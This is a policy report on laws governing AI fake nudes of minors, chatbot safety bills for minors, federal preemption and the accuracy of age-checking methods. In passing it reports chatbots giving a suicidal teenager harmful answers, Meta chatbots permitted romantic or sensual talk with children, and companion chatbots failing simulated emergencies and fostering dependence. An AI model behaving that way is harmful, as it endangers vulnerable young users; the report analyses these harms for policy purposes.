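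The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, narrows the first gap. The Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of a real person without consent, including an AI fake. If the person shown is a minor, the crime requires an intent to humiliate or harass the minor, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum sentence is three years. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, got 15 years in September 2026. His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who shared one fake. It is an even poorer guide for a 14-year-old who shared a fake of a classmate, whose case would normally go to a juvenile court.

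### The 48-hour removal rule

Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image, and identical copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers websites and apps where users can post content, and the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The deadline is shorter than the 2.6 days that companies took on average to remove images of children after NCMEC notified them in 2025.

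The FTC enforces the rule. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained to the public how to complain. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform by early December. Without published figures on requests and removal times, outsiders can't tell whether that is because platforms are complying or because the FTC is slow.

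Civil-liberties groups object that the rule encourages platforms to delete lawful content. If a moderator is 99 percent sure that a request is bogus, leaving the image up still carries an expected penalty of up to $531 (0.01 × $53,088), while the Act shields platforms from liability for removals made in good faith. Unlike copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest its removal. A politician could use a false request to suppress an embarrassing but lawful photo, and Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law himself.

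Supporters reply that a request must include a signature and a good-faith statement that the image is nonconsensual, and that a longer review would let a fake spread through a school before anyone acted. For images of minors, supporters have the better argument, because very few sexual images of minors are lawful, so wrongful removals do little harm. The objection is much stronger for images of adults. Congress could partly address it by allowing appeals after removal, without changing the deadline.

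Teenagers who don't want to contact a platform can use a free NCMEC service, also called Take It Down. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and participating platforms search for matches. In 2025 people used it to seek the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos. Fingerprints work only for images someone already knows about, so they can't stop a new fake from appearing.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

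The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people for publishing a fake but not for creating one, and an app that makes a fake for one user without hosting it may not count as a platform under the Act. Minnesota therefore regulated the tools that make these images. Its law, the first of its kind in the country, prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

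xAI sued five days earlier. It accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But it argues that the law also bans satire, art and science, and its complaint included scantily clad pictures of Trump and Musk to make the point, as MPR News (2026) reported. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps and Grok's conduct but agrees that the law is far too broad. Minnesota answers that AI tools generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material and that a state may act against the tools that make it possible.

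No court has settled the free-speech question. On September 4, a district judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission.

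A law limited to images of minors would be easier to defend. In 2014, the same appeals court upheld a man's conviction for pasting a child's face onto a sexual picture of adults, even though it applied the strictest free-speech test. Such a law would also avoid the problem of satirical pictures of politicians. But the tool would have to recognize that the person in a photo is under 18, which is hard to do reliably for a 16-year-old. Developers would probably have to block the undressing of any real person who looks young, so some adults would have their own photos refused. That is a small inconvenience compared with what happened to the girls in Lancaster. Enforcement is a greater difficulty, because a $500,000 penalty will deter xAI far more than someone who runs an app anonymously from abroad.

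## Laws and bills on chatbots used by minors

Hardly anyone defends fake nudes of children, but legislators disagree about chatbots because the same chatbot can help one teenager and endanger another. They are debating whether to keep minors away from some chatbots, change how chatbots behave, or leave the decision to parents.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), from Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18. The Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Schatz, would instead give parents control over minors' accounts. The Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would sort chatbots into three tiers, each with its own rules. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, calls for outside audits, according to Ripon Advance's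 *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House has passed milder chatbot rules as part of a larger package, which the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) summarizes.

| Measure | Main requirement | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | No AI companions for minors | US attorney general, up to $250,000 per violation; states can seek court orders | Judiciary Committee approved it on April 30, 2026 |
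| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Parental consent and family accounts | FTC and state attorneys general | Commerce Committee approved it on August 5, 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Different rules for three tiers of chatbots | FTC and state attorneys general | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Risk assessments and limits on emotional manipulation | Annual independent audits | In the Commerce Committee since June 2026 |
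| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Notices, crisis referrals and company policies | FTC and state attorneys general | House passed it on June 29, 2026 |
| Addictive Design Act | Limits on addictive features | Up to $5,000 per affected minor | Proposed by Rep. Becca Balint of Vermont |
| New York's companion law | Notices and crisis referrals for all ages | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 5, 2025 |
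| California's SB 243 | Notices, crisis protocols and extra rules for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |

Like Wyden's draft on unemployment benefits, the federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

### Banning companion chatbots

The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in front of parents whose children died or hurt themselves after using chatbots, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). For families like theirs, an advantage of a ban is that it doesn't depend on parents noticing a problem or on safeguards still working after months of conversation.

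New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill, S 9051, then still needed the governor's signature. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots. He feared its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

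In the tests with simulated emergencies, general assistants did much better than companion chatbots. This offers some support for a ban on companion chatbots alone, because teenagers who switched to assistants would probably be safer. If a ban also covered assistants, some teenagers might turn to obscure apps that ignore American law, and others would lose the only place where they talk about their problems.

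### How the definition of a companion decides a case

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general assistant such as ChatGPT for homework. Most evenings she also tells it that she feels sad and left out at school, and it gives sympathetic replies that draw on what she wrote the week before.

The GUARD Act defines an AI companion as an open-ended chatbot that meets two conditions. It must behave "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also show lasting affection, engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or present itself as a character or social being. The girl's evening conversations involve emotional disclosures, and a sympathetic reply arguably simulates an emotional interaction. If so, the assistant would be an AI companion, and the company would have to block her from using it. She could lose the homework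 help too, unless the company built a version for minors that avoids emotional conversations.

The committee changed this definition before approving the bill. The original covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or emotional interaction, so a company could argue that it had designed its assistant for other purposes. Under the new wording, coverage depends on what the chatbot does. The committee also limited the age checks, which the original required for every open-ended chatbot, to companions. That change exempts general assistants only if they don't count as companions. Civil liberties groups call the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

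The CHAT Act 2.0, by contrast, would probably not apply to a general assistant, which has many purposes. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that exists for "the primary purpose" of simulating emotional interaction, friendship or therapy, or primarily for education. If so, the company would not have to refer the girl to a crisis line or alert her parents, even if she wrote about suicide. An algebra tutor would count as a companion, however, because the definition includes educational chatbots.

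California's law covers systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which describes most general assistants. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act applies to any service whose primary function is to provide an open-ended chatbot, whether or not anyone uses it as a friend.

| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Does it cover the girl's assistant? | Result for her |
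|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | How the chatbot behaves | Probably | She loses access |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | The chatbot's primary purpose | Probably not | No protection |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | The service's primary function | Yes | A parent must consent |
| California's SB 243 | What the chatbot can do | Probably | Reminders and a crisis protocol |

The CHATBOT Act's test might exclude a chatbot built into a social network such as Instagram, because the chatbot is not the network's primary function. Yet Meta's internal rules had allowed this kind of chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

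*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

A law that defines companion chatbots by their purpose misses the assistants that most teenagers use. If the law defines them by their behavior instead, an assistant can be banned for giving a sympathetic answer. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring basic safeguards, such as a crisis response, for every open-ended chatbot and limiting any ban to products that companies sell as companions.

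### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

New York requires companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a person, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California requires a reminder and a suggestion to take a break every three hours for users a company knows to be minors. The GUARD Act would require a notice at the start of every conversation with any open-ended chatbot. Its original version also called for one every 30 minutes. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require hourly reminders on apps for friendship or therapy.

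A three-hour interval is too long to affect most minors, since those who use AI spend only about an hour with it on the days they use it.

Even frequent notices may not prevent attachment, because people can become attached to something they know isn't human. When Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, it already displayed a message that everything its characters said was made up. The experiment with 11-to-15-year-olds supports making a chatbot's whole manner less personal, not just adding a label.

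Laws that require notices may be easier to defend in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts may apply a lenient free-speech test to laws that make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products.

### Responding to signs of self-harm

California and New York both require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. The KIDS Act would require chatbots to offer minors a crisis hotline in response to prompts about suicide. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of the CHATBOT Act would go further by also requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

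The additional duty matters more than the referral. If the Raine family's allegations are correct, Adam had already been shown the hotline and needed the chatbot to stop giving him harmful answers.

The GUARD Act would make it a federal offense for a company to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to kill or injure themselves. The fine could be up to $250,000. The original version also covered chatbots that encourage or promote suicide, and it protected users of all ages. Under the new wording, prosecutors might struggle to prove a case in which a chatbot only validated what a teenager already felt.

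The CHAT Act 2.0 would also require companies to notify a parent whenever a minor expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a companion chatbot. A parent who knows can remove dangerous objects and find a doctor. But the bill has no exception for a teenager whose parent is causing the distress. Conversations about suicide or self-harm are also rare, so many alerts would be false alarms even with an accurate detector. The SAFE KIDS Act would limit alerts to cases where a minor is at risk of imminent harm, which is a better balance.

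The CHAT Act 2.0 would also bar companion chatbots from offering minors crisis counseling or trying to calm them down. The ban is understandable, since companion chatbots did badly in tests. But a teenager who messages one at two in the morning and won't call a hotline would get no other help.

### Barring sexual and romantic talk

California's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors, or telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. It does not prohibit a chatbot from acting as the girlfriend of a 14-year-old user. The CHAT Act 2.0 would prohibit this by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against both simulated romance and sexually explicit conversation with minors.

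The GUARD Act would fine companies up to $250,000 per offense if they knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that erotically describes or simulates sexual conduct to minors. Its ban on AI companions would also rule out most romantic roleplay.

Rules limiting what chatbots may say to minors are harder to defend in court than rules requiring notices. The Congressional Research Service explains that laws restricting speech because of its content often face *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding free-speech test. The Supreme Court has been more lenient toward a law that kept minors from sexual material that is obscene for their age. A rule against sexually explicit conversation is therefore easier to defend than one against romantic conversation, since romance is a theme of many novels for teenagers.

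### Limiting features that encourage dependence

Legislators have targeted several chatbot features that may keep minors talking. The SAFE KIDS Act would bar chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence. The CHAT Act 2.0 would require friendship apps to show a break reminder every 90 minutes and would prohibit them from remembering a minor's earlier conversations.

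The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies can keep and use memories from children's conversations. When the Commerce Committee took up the bill, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period, because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory puts children at risk (Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

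Under Balint's Addictive Design Act, such features could cost a company up to $5,000 for each minor they affect, or up to $500 million for a feature that affects 100,000 minors. This would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine that counts one product decision as one violation.

The evidence that chatbots make minors dependent is weak, which is a reason to start with rules that take little away from users. A child loses almost nothing if an app stops awarding badges or sending unprompted messages. A ban on memory removes a useful feature and could also prevent a chatbot from connecting a child's hint of despair today with one from last week, although the CHAT Act 2.0 allows companies to keep the information they need to comply with its rules. A ban on fostering "unhealthy" dependence leaves companies to guess when dependence becomes unhealthy.

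Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, is more skeptical. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she advises against legal time limits, bans on targeted advertising and what she calls the "addiction" narrative. She instead wants targeted safeguards against documented harms, including rules for conversations about suicide, clear standards for chatbots that offer professional services, and a setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage. This would leave most teenagers' use alone, but rules made only after harm is documented may come too late for the first children affected.

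### Giving parents control

Under the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. Teenagers would need a parent's verified consent. With a family account, parents could limit time on the chatbot, turn off notifications and purchases, decide how long its memory lasts, and read every conversation. The most protective settings would apply by default. The bill's supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers to the America First Policy Institute.

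The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the bill would impose one way of raising children on every family, and calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The bill's details support part of this criticism. If parents consent but don't want a family account, the company must lock the teenager's settings at the most protective level. Parents who trust their 17-year-old would have to open a supervised family account to loosen them.

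Privacy is a more serious objection, because secrecy is part of a chatbot's appeal. If parents can read everything, a teenager who is gay, pregnant or afraid of a parent may stop asking the chatbot for help. The bill could still let parents protect younger children by giving them full records for those under 13, while limiting them to alerts about serious danger for teenagers.

Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also warns that chatbot services would have to collect more sensitive data, and that users would have to verify their age to get access. The bill expressly does not require age verification. But a company is liable if a reasonable person would have known that a user was a minor, so it would have a strong incentive to check users' ages.

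Some companies introduced parental controls before any law required them. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed new controls.

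Companies can make such changes faster than Congress can, and adjust them when they don't work. But companies can also reverse them, which is why state attorneys general want limits on any buyer of Character.AI. Many of these changes followed lawsuits and hearings, so they are poor evidence that companies would have acted without outside pressure.

### Audits and the right to sue

Most of these rules depend on facts that only the company can see, such as how often a safeguard fails. The SAFE KIDS Act would therefore require risk assessments before a chatbot becomes available to children, and yearly independent audits with public summaries. An auditor could check the figures that companies now publish about themselves, such as OpenAI's figures on how its models handle conversations about suicide, as long as the company didn't choose the test conversations.

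California lets people harmed by a violation of SB 243 sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. This allows enforcement even when a regulator lacks the staff or the will to act. It can also lead to suits over minor technical violations, because a missing reminder is easier to prove than an injury. Markey's bill also included a right to sue, but the Commerce Committee removed it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

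The other federal bills rely on public officials for enforcement. Under the CHAT Act 2.0, state attorneys general could win compensation for residents. Under the GUARD Act, they could only ask a court to stop a violation. Only the US attorney general could seek the $250,000 penalties for violating the ban, so a federal administration that opposed regulating AI could choose not to seek them.

The main state suits against chatbot companies so far, including the eight against OpenAI, rely mostly on older laws and have not tested the new chatbot laws.

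### Should federal law override state law?

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The case for it is that definitions differ between states, so a company might have to treat the same 15-year-old differently in each one. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. ACT, a trade group for app developers, supports the CHATBOT Act's approach but wants stronger preemption to avoid "adding to the patchwork of state laws" (*By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered*, 2026).

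State officials say that states have passed protections while Congress has not. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. The order said the draft should not override state child-safety laws. That exception applies only to the administration's own proposal and does not bind Congress, so Appalach AI's *Congress Moves on AI Chatbot Safety* goes too far in concluding that states can add stricter rules even if a federal law passes. An executive order also can't cancel a state law by itself. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried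 to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June 2026 the White House was offering to support federal online safety laws for children, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. Families could gain national rules but lose stronger state ones.

Two broader drafts would also preempt state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Rules on how a finished chatbot treats minors might survive, although companies could argue that such rules force them to develop their models differently.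 A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The House's KIDS Act has a much weaker form of preemption. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and it expressly keeps product liability law and state laws that protect minors better. Cantwell and Blumenthal still object. Cantwell argued that the language would have blocked landmark cases against social media companies, but Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible, answered that it was written to let states pass stronger laws (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). The bill's text supports Pallone. The Center for Democracy and Technology also considers the clause "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House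 Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Companies could still argue in court that a particular state law obstructs what Congress intended, and families would have to wait for a ruling.

The GUARD Act likewise would not override any state law that is at least as protective. Such a federal minimum would give children in every state some protection while keeping the California and New York laws in force, but companies would still have to comply with different laws in different states. The midterms made Congress more likely to choose this approach, because Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee from January. Trump could veto a bill that leaves state laws in place.

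### Do any of these measures reduce harm?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has made minors safer. The New York and California laws have been in force for about a year, and deaths are too rare to reveal a modest effect. California has roughly 2.6 million people aged 14 to 18. At the national rate of 9 suicides per 100,000, about 234 of them would die in a year, and chance could move that number up or down by about 30 (twice the square root of 234). A law that prevented 5 percent of these deaths would save about 12 lives a year, too few to distinguish from chance variation in the totals.

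The evidence is better for particular safeguards than for laws. The tutoring chatbot in the Turkish math experiment prevented most of the harm to learning. But the chatbot bills mostly address other harms, and the CHATBOT Act, as introduced, exempts products that only teach. For self-harm, the only evidence is from tests of newer models, which had mixed results and don't show how the models' replies affect real teenagers.

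Some of the measures would produce more data. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though a rising number could mean better detection, more distress or more users. The KIDS Act would provide better evidence by funding a four-year study that follows minors to examine how chatbots affect their mental health. The CHAT Act 2.0 would also order a study, but only of harms such as self-harm and emotional dependency, so it couldn't show what teenagers would lose if a law cut them off from a chatbot that was helping them.

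## How age checks work and what they cost

Most rules that treat minors differently work only if a company knows which of its users are minors. *Age assurance* is any method of finding out a user's age or age band, including verifying it with a document, estimating it from a face and inferring it from behavior. The most accurate methods usually require the most personal data, although cryptography could change that.

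### Six ways to check an age

| Method | Data collected | Who holds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed birth date | The chatbot company | Children lie |
| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | The company or an outside vendor | Borrowed or forged documents, people who have none, leaks |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | Usually a vendor, sometimes only the user's device | Errors near the age limit, someone else's face |
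| Inference from behavior | Account history, hours of use, topics of conversation | The chatbot company | New or shared accounts, unusual habits |
| App store or operating system signal | An age band tied to the user's account | Apple, Google or another operator | Shared devices, websites opened in a browser |
| Cryptographic proof | A yes-or-no answer or an age band | The site gets the answer, and the issuer keeps the birth date | Borrowed phones, people without a digital credential |

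Self-declaration puts almost no burden on users but is easy to evade. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked eight large platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Discord, how they handled age limits in the first seven months of 2024. Children under 13 could open accounts fairly easily because many of the services only asked for their age, according to Medianet (2025).

In a document check, the user photographs a driver's license or passport. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the birth date, and often compares the photo on the document with a selfie. The check can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, but whoever runs it has to handle the user's name, face and perhaps home address.

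Facial age estimation uses a program trained on photos of people whose ages are known. The program estimates a user's age from a selfie, or only whether the user is over the age limit, and doesn't try to identify them. Most vendors in Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial kept no images after the estimate, and two could do the whole analysis on the user's own device, according to the trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025).

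Inference relies on data a company already has. An account used to ask about ninth-grade algebra every weekday afternoon probably belongs to a teenager, but it could belong to a teacher. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company has to keep analyzing people's activity, and it knows little about someone who has just signed up or never logs in.

An app store can instead establish a user's age once and send an age range to each app that requests it. Users then don't have to send documents to every app, but a mistake in the store's records affects all the apps that rely on them.

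A cryptographic proof can reveal even less. Suppose a state motor vehicle agency puts a digitally signed credential containing a user's birth date on the user's phone. To show a site that the user is over 18, the phone computes a *zero-knowledge proof* that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The site can check the proof against the agency's public key without learning the date, the name or the signature. If the proof is well designed, the site and the agency couldn't use it to identify the user even if they compared records. But the proof only shows that an adult's credential is on the phone, so a child who can unlock a parent's phone may still pass.

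### How accurate face estimation is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation programs on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 version of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programs' estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were off by an average of 2.2 to 5.9 years on the immigration office photos.

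With errors of that size, a company needs a safety margin above 18. Under a *Challenge-25* rule, for example, it admits people who look at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof of age. The table shows, for three of the programs, the share of people at each age who were judged to be 25 or older.

| Program | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
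| Yoti (newest of three versions) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Unissey | 4.7% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 25.2% | 42.4% |

Regula's program would wrongly pass about one 17-year-old in 40. But 96 percent of 18-year-olds would have to show other proof of age, because the program can't tell them from 17-year-olds. Young adults therefore bear most of the burden of keeping out older teenagers.

Error rates also differ by sex and region of birth. Among 17-year-olds born in East Africa, Yoti's program estimated the ages of 11 percent of the girls and about 1 percent of the boys at 25 or older. For those born in Eastern Europe, the figures were 5 percent and 0.6 percent. Most programs wrongly passed girls more often than boys, so the same threshold protects girls less.

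These tests may overstate how well the technology works in practice. Most programs did worse on border photos, which are taken with webcams and so more closely resemble selfies taken at home. The evaluation also didn't cover disguises, makeup or other ways of fooling the camera.

The programs are improving, however. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the gaps between demographic groups had narrowed by May 15, 2026. By then, the best program wrongly passed 1.7 percent of minors under a Challenge-25 rule, plus or minus one percentage point. The figure is probably for 17-year-olds, since the best program in August 2025 wrongly passed 1.9 percent of them.

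The Australian trial ran more than 27,000 facial tests, mostly on school students. With a limit of 16 and no safety margin, the systems wrongly passed 73 percent of 15-year-olds and 59 percent of 14-year-olds, even with two especially poor performers excluded. If the systems had been as likely to guess too low as too high, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed, so the systems must have tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. They also wrongly rejected 13.9 percent of 16-year-olds according to the trial's table, or 8.5 percent according to its text.

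The trial recommends using another method to check people near the age limit. For a limit of 18, its example is to accept anyone who appears to be at least 21, reject anyone who appears to be under 15, and check everyone else another way. For chatbots, that middle group would include most older teenagers and many college students.

The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest, a difference of 18 percent. This was acceptable under the rule of thumb the trial used, which comes from US employment law. But an average error doesn't show how often a system wrongly blocks or admits people in each group, and the trial's report says this needs further study.

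### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 10 percent are minors. An age check catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

A third of the people flagged are adults (45,000 ÷ 135,000), even though the check correctly classifies 95 percent of adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a small error rate affects many of them. If only 2 percent of users were minors, the same check would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of those flagged would be adults.

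A company can catch more minors by raising the age people must appear to be, but it will flag more adults. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated both error rates for several thresholds. The next table applies the rates for Yoti's newest program to the same million users.

| Must appear to be at least | Minors wrongly passed | Adults asked for other proof | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
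| 22 | 4,800 | 47,700 | 33% |
| 25 | 1,600 | 82,800 | 46% |
| 28 | 400 | 136,800 | 58% |
| 31 | 100 | 194,400 | 66% |

Each increase in the age threshold catches fewer additional minors than the one before. Raising it from 22 to 25 catches 3,200 more minors and flags 11 more adults for each of them, while raising it from 28 to 31 catches 300 more minors and flags 192 more adults for each. The calculation assumes adult users are spread evenly between ages 18 and 71. A chatbot popular with students would flag a larger share of its adults.

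An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses little if the chatbot only becomes more cautious, but loses more if they have to upload a passport. Mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult may also be a less serious error than mistaking a 12-year-old for one, and the programs rarely mistake a 12-year-old for a 25-year-old.

### What people do when a law requires checks

People can avoid some age checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else by routing their internet traffic through a server there. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, the VPN provider Proton reported that its hourly sign-ups in Britain had risen by more than 1,400 percent.

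David Lang and colleagues found a comparable shift in American states with similar laws when they compared Google searches there with searches elsewhere. After the laws took effect, searches for the largest pornography site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs by 24 percent. A law can therefore move users to sites with fewer safeguards. The figures don't measure how many minors got around the checks, because most of these people may have been adults who didn't want to show identification.

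Australia's social media rule offers the best evidence about children. Since December 10, 2025, it has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It published the first results, *Early days, early insights* (2026), in July.

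After three months, the share of children with an account had fallen from 52 to 42 percent. But more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). Parents also knew less about what their children were doing. Children can watch videos on some platforms without an account, which helps explain why use hardly changed even though fewer children had accounts. A chatbot that works without a login would have the same loophole.

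The regulator mainly blames platforms for implementing age checks badly, Internet Retailing reported. A commercial survey by the research firm Pureprofile supports this view. Only 31 percent of the children surveyed had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Some children had switched to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids.

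Australia's social media ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year, Meta said in iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. That count doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

There is no sign so far that Australian children replaced social media with chatbots. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the regulator found no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. But their social media use also changed little, so few children had any reason to look for a replacement. The results cover only three months, and better age checks could lead to different ones.

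### What companies do now

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets a version for minors, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay. An adult given this version by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to the vendor Persona.

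When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it introduced a similar combination of its own prediction model and outside tools, including Persona's. In the Australian trial, the average error of Persona's face estimates ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years, depending on the group tested. Meta uses face estimation when an Instagram user tries to change their date of birth, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial, and Snap uses it when people create accounts or open age-sensitive features.

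These companies use the more intrusive checks only for people whose age is in doubt, so most adults don't have to show a document. But adults whose age is misjudged have to send sensitive data, such as a selfie or document, to correct the mistake. In the example of a million users, 45,000 adults would have to do this.

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a hacker had broken into the systems of an outside customer service provider and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A promise to delete images after an automated check does not protect users if the company or its contractors keep images submitted for appeals.

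### Why the ruling on pornography may not cover chatbots

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law on pornography sites. The law requires a site to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In earlier cases the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws that restricted adults' access to such material online, and usually ruled against them.

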